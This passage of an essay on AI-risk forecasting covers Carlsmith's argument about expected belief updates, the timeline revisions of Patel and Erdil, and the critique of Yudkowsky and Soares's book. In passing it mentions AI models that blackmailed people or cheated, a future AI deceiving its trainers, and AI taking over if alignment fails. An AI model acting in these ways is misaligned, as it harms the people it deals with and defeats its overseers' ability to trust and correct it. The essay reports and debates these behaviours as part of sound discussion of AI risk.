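Carlsmith also makes an argument against doubters that doesn't depend on why they doubt. He noticed that each time a better AI model came out, many people who had not worried about AI risk became much more worried. This could be reasonable if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly. But someone who can already predict that a future model will make them more worried should be more worried now.

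The argument follows from the rules of probability, which require a person's confidence today to equal the average of the confidence levels they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% but thinks there is a 60% chance that they will later put it at 2%. Even if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero, the average is 1.2%, so 1% is too low. In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their confidence in something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will increase tenfold.

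It can be reasonable to expect your estimate of a risk to rise slightly. Sam thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will far surpass humans, and a 2.5% chance of catastrophe if it does. His current estimate of the risk is therefore 2%, and it will probably rise to 2.5% when such AI arrives. This likely rise is balanced by a 20% chance that such AI never arrives and his estimate falls to zero. He could not reasonably expect his estimate to rise to 20%.

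Carlsmith's argument applies only to people who expect their worry to respond to evidence. Someone who expects to panic only because others do has no reason to panic early. The argument also applies to believers, who should be less worried now if they expect the evidence to reassure them later. Carlsmith's challenge is for people who have not considered how worried they expect to be. A doubter who expects AI to keep improving, but does not expect to become more worried, can consistently remain calm.

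The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous problems, in 88 hours. He also cites the evaluation organization METR, which concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

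Patel has invested in Mechanize, a company that trains AI to do people's jobs, and a critic could point out that he might benefit if others expect powerful AI soon. But according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he was already an investor in 2025, when he says he still expected a longer wait, so the investment does not explain why he changed his mind. By Carlsmith's standard, the change was reasonable if the progress surprised him, and Patel says he would not have believed his present view a couple of months earlier. The change concerns capability, so it would affect Rosa's estimate of the risk much more than Sam's.

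Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same progress and still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will start improving itself explosively within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of explosive improvement above 50%. Erdil argues that there is not enough evidence that AI can keep making itself much better without more computing power and data. This is a claim about AI research, so someone who disagrees can look for such evidence without speculating about why Erdil believes it.

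Erdil's own forecasts have moved to earlier dates. In *AI Timelines*, from his time at the research organization Epoch AI, his median forecast was that AI could do 99% of remote jobs in 40 years. In 2025 he expected artificial general intelligence in 2045 or later. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are about different milestones. But a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should ask whether he can predict the next revision.

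### Arguments from people with a stake

Erdil also wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. They published it in November 2025 on the website of Mechanize, which Patel had introduced that spring as a company "dedicated to automating all work". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Mechanize should close. The following August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the company. The three clearly had a motive to find the book unconvincing.

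However, Erdil already expected a long wait for powerful AI before Mechanize existed, so the company did not cause that belief. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi, who thinks the founders are wrong, says founding the company made sense given what they believed. The belief may therefore have led to the financial interest, though the interest could still make the founders slower to change their minds.

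Even so, readers can check the essay's main arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Nobody could have predicted that evolution would produce people who enjoy ice cream, and they conclude that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is therefore more like a child learning the values of its culture, which is much more predictable.

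They also object that the theory is untestable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which AI models blackmailed people or cheated as evidence of alien motives, but say that friendly behavior reveals little because companies train models to act friendly. The reasoning behind Carlsmith's argument applies here too. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the theory, and thinks that a test has a 30% chance of revealing serious misbehavior if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Misbehavior should raise their confidence to 75%, so a clean result must lower it, to about 44%. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat friendly behavior as weak evidence against their theory, but they can't disregard it.

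A commenter on a forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI might think of it too. Another commenter argued that an AI would not need alien motives to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous enough. Neither reply mentions or depends on Mechanize's business.

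The essay's argument about testing is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe, because a failure would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that AI will pass through a long middle stage, when it can cause trouble but is too weak to take over, and that people can find and correct problems then. Whether they are right depends partly on how quickly AI gets through that stage, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about that.
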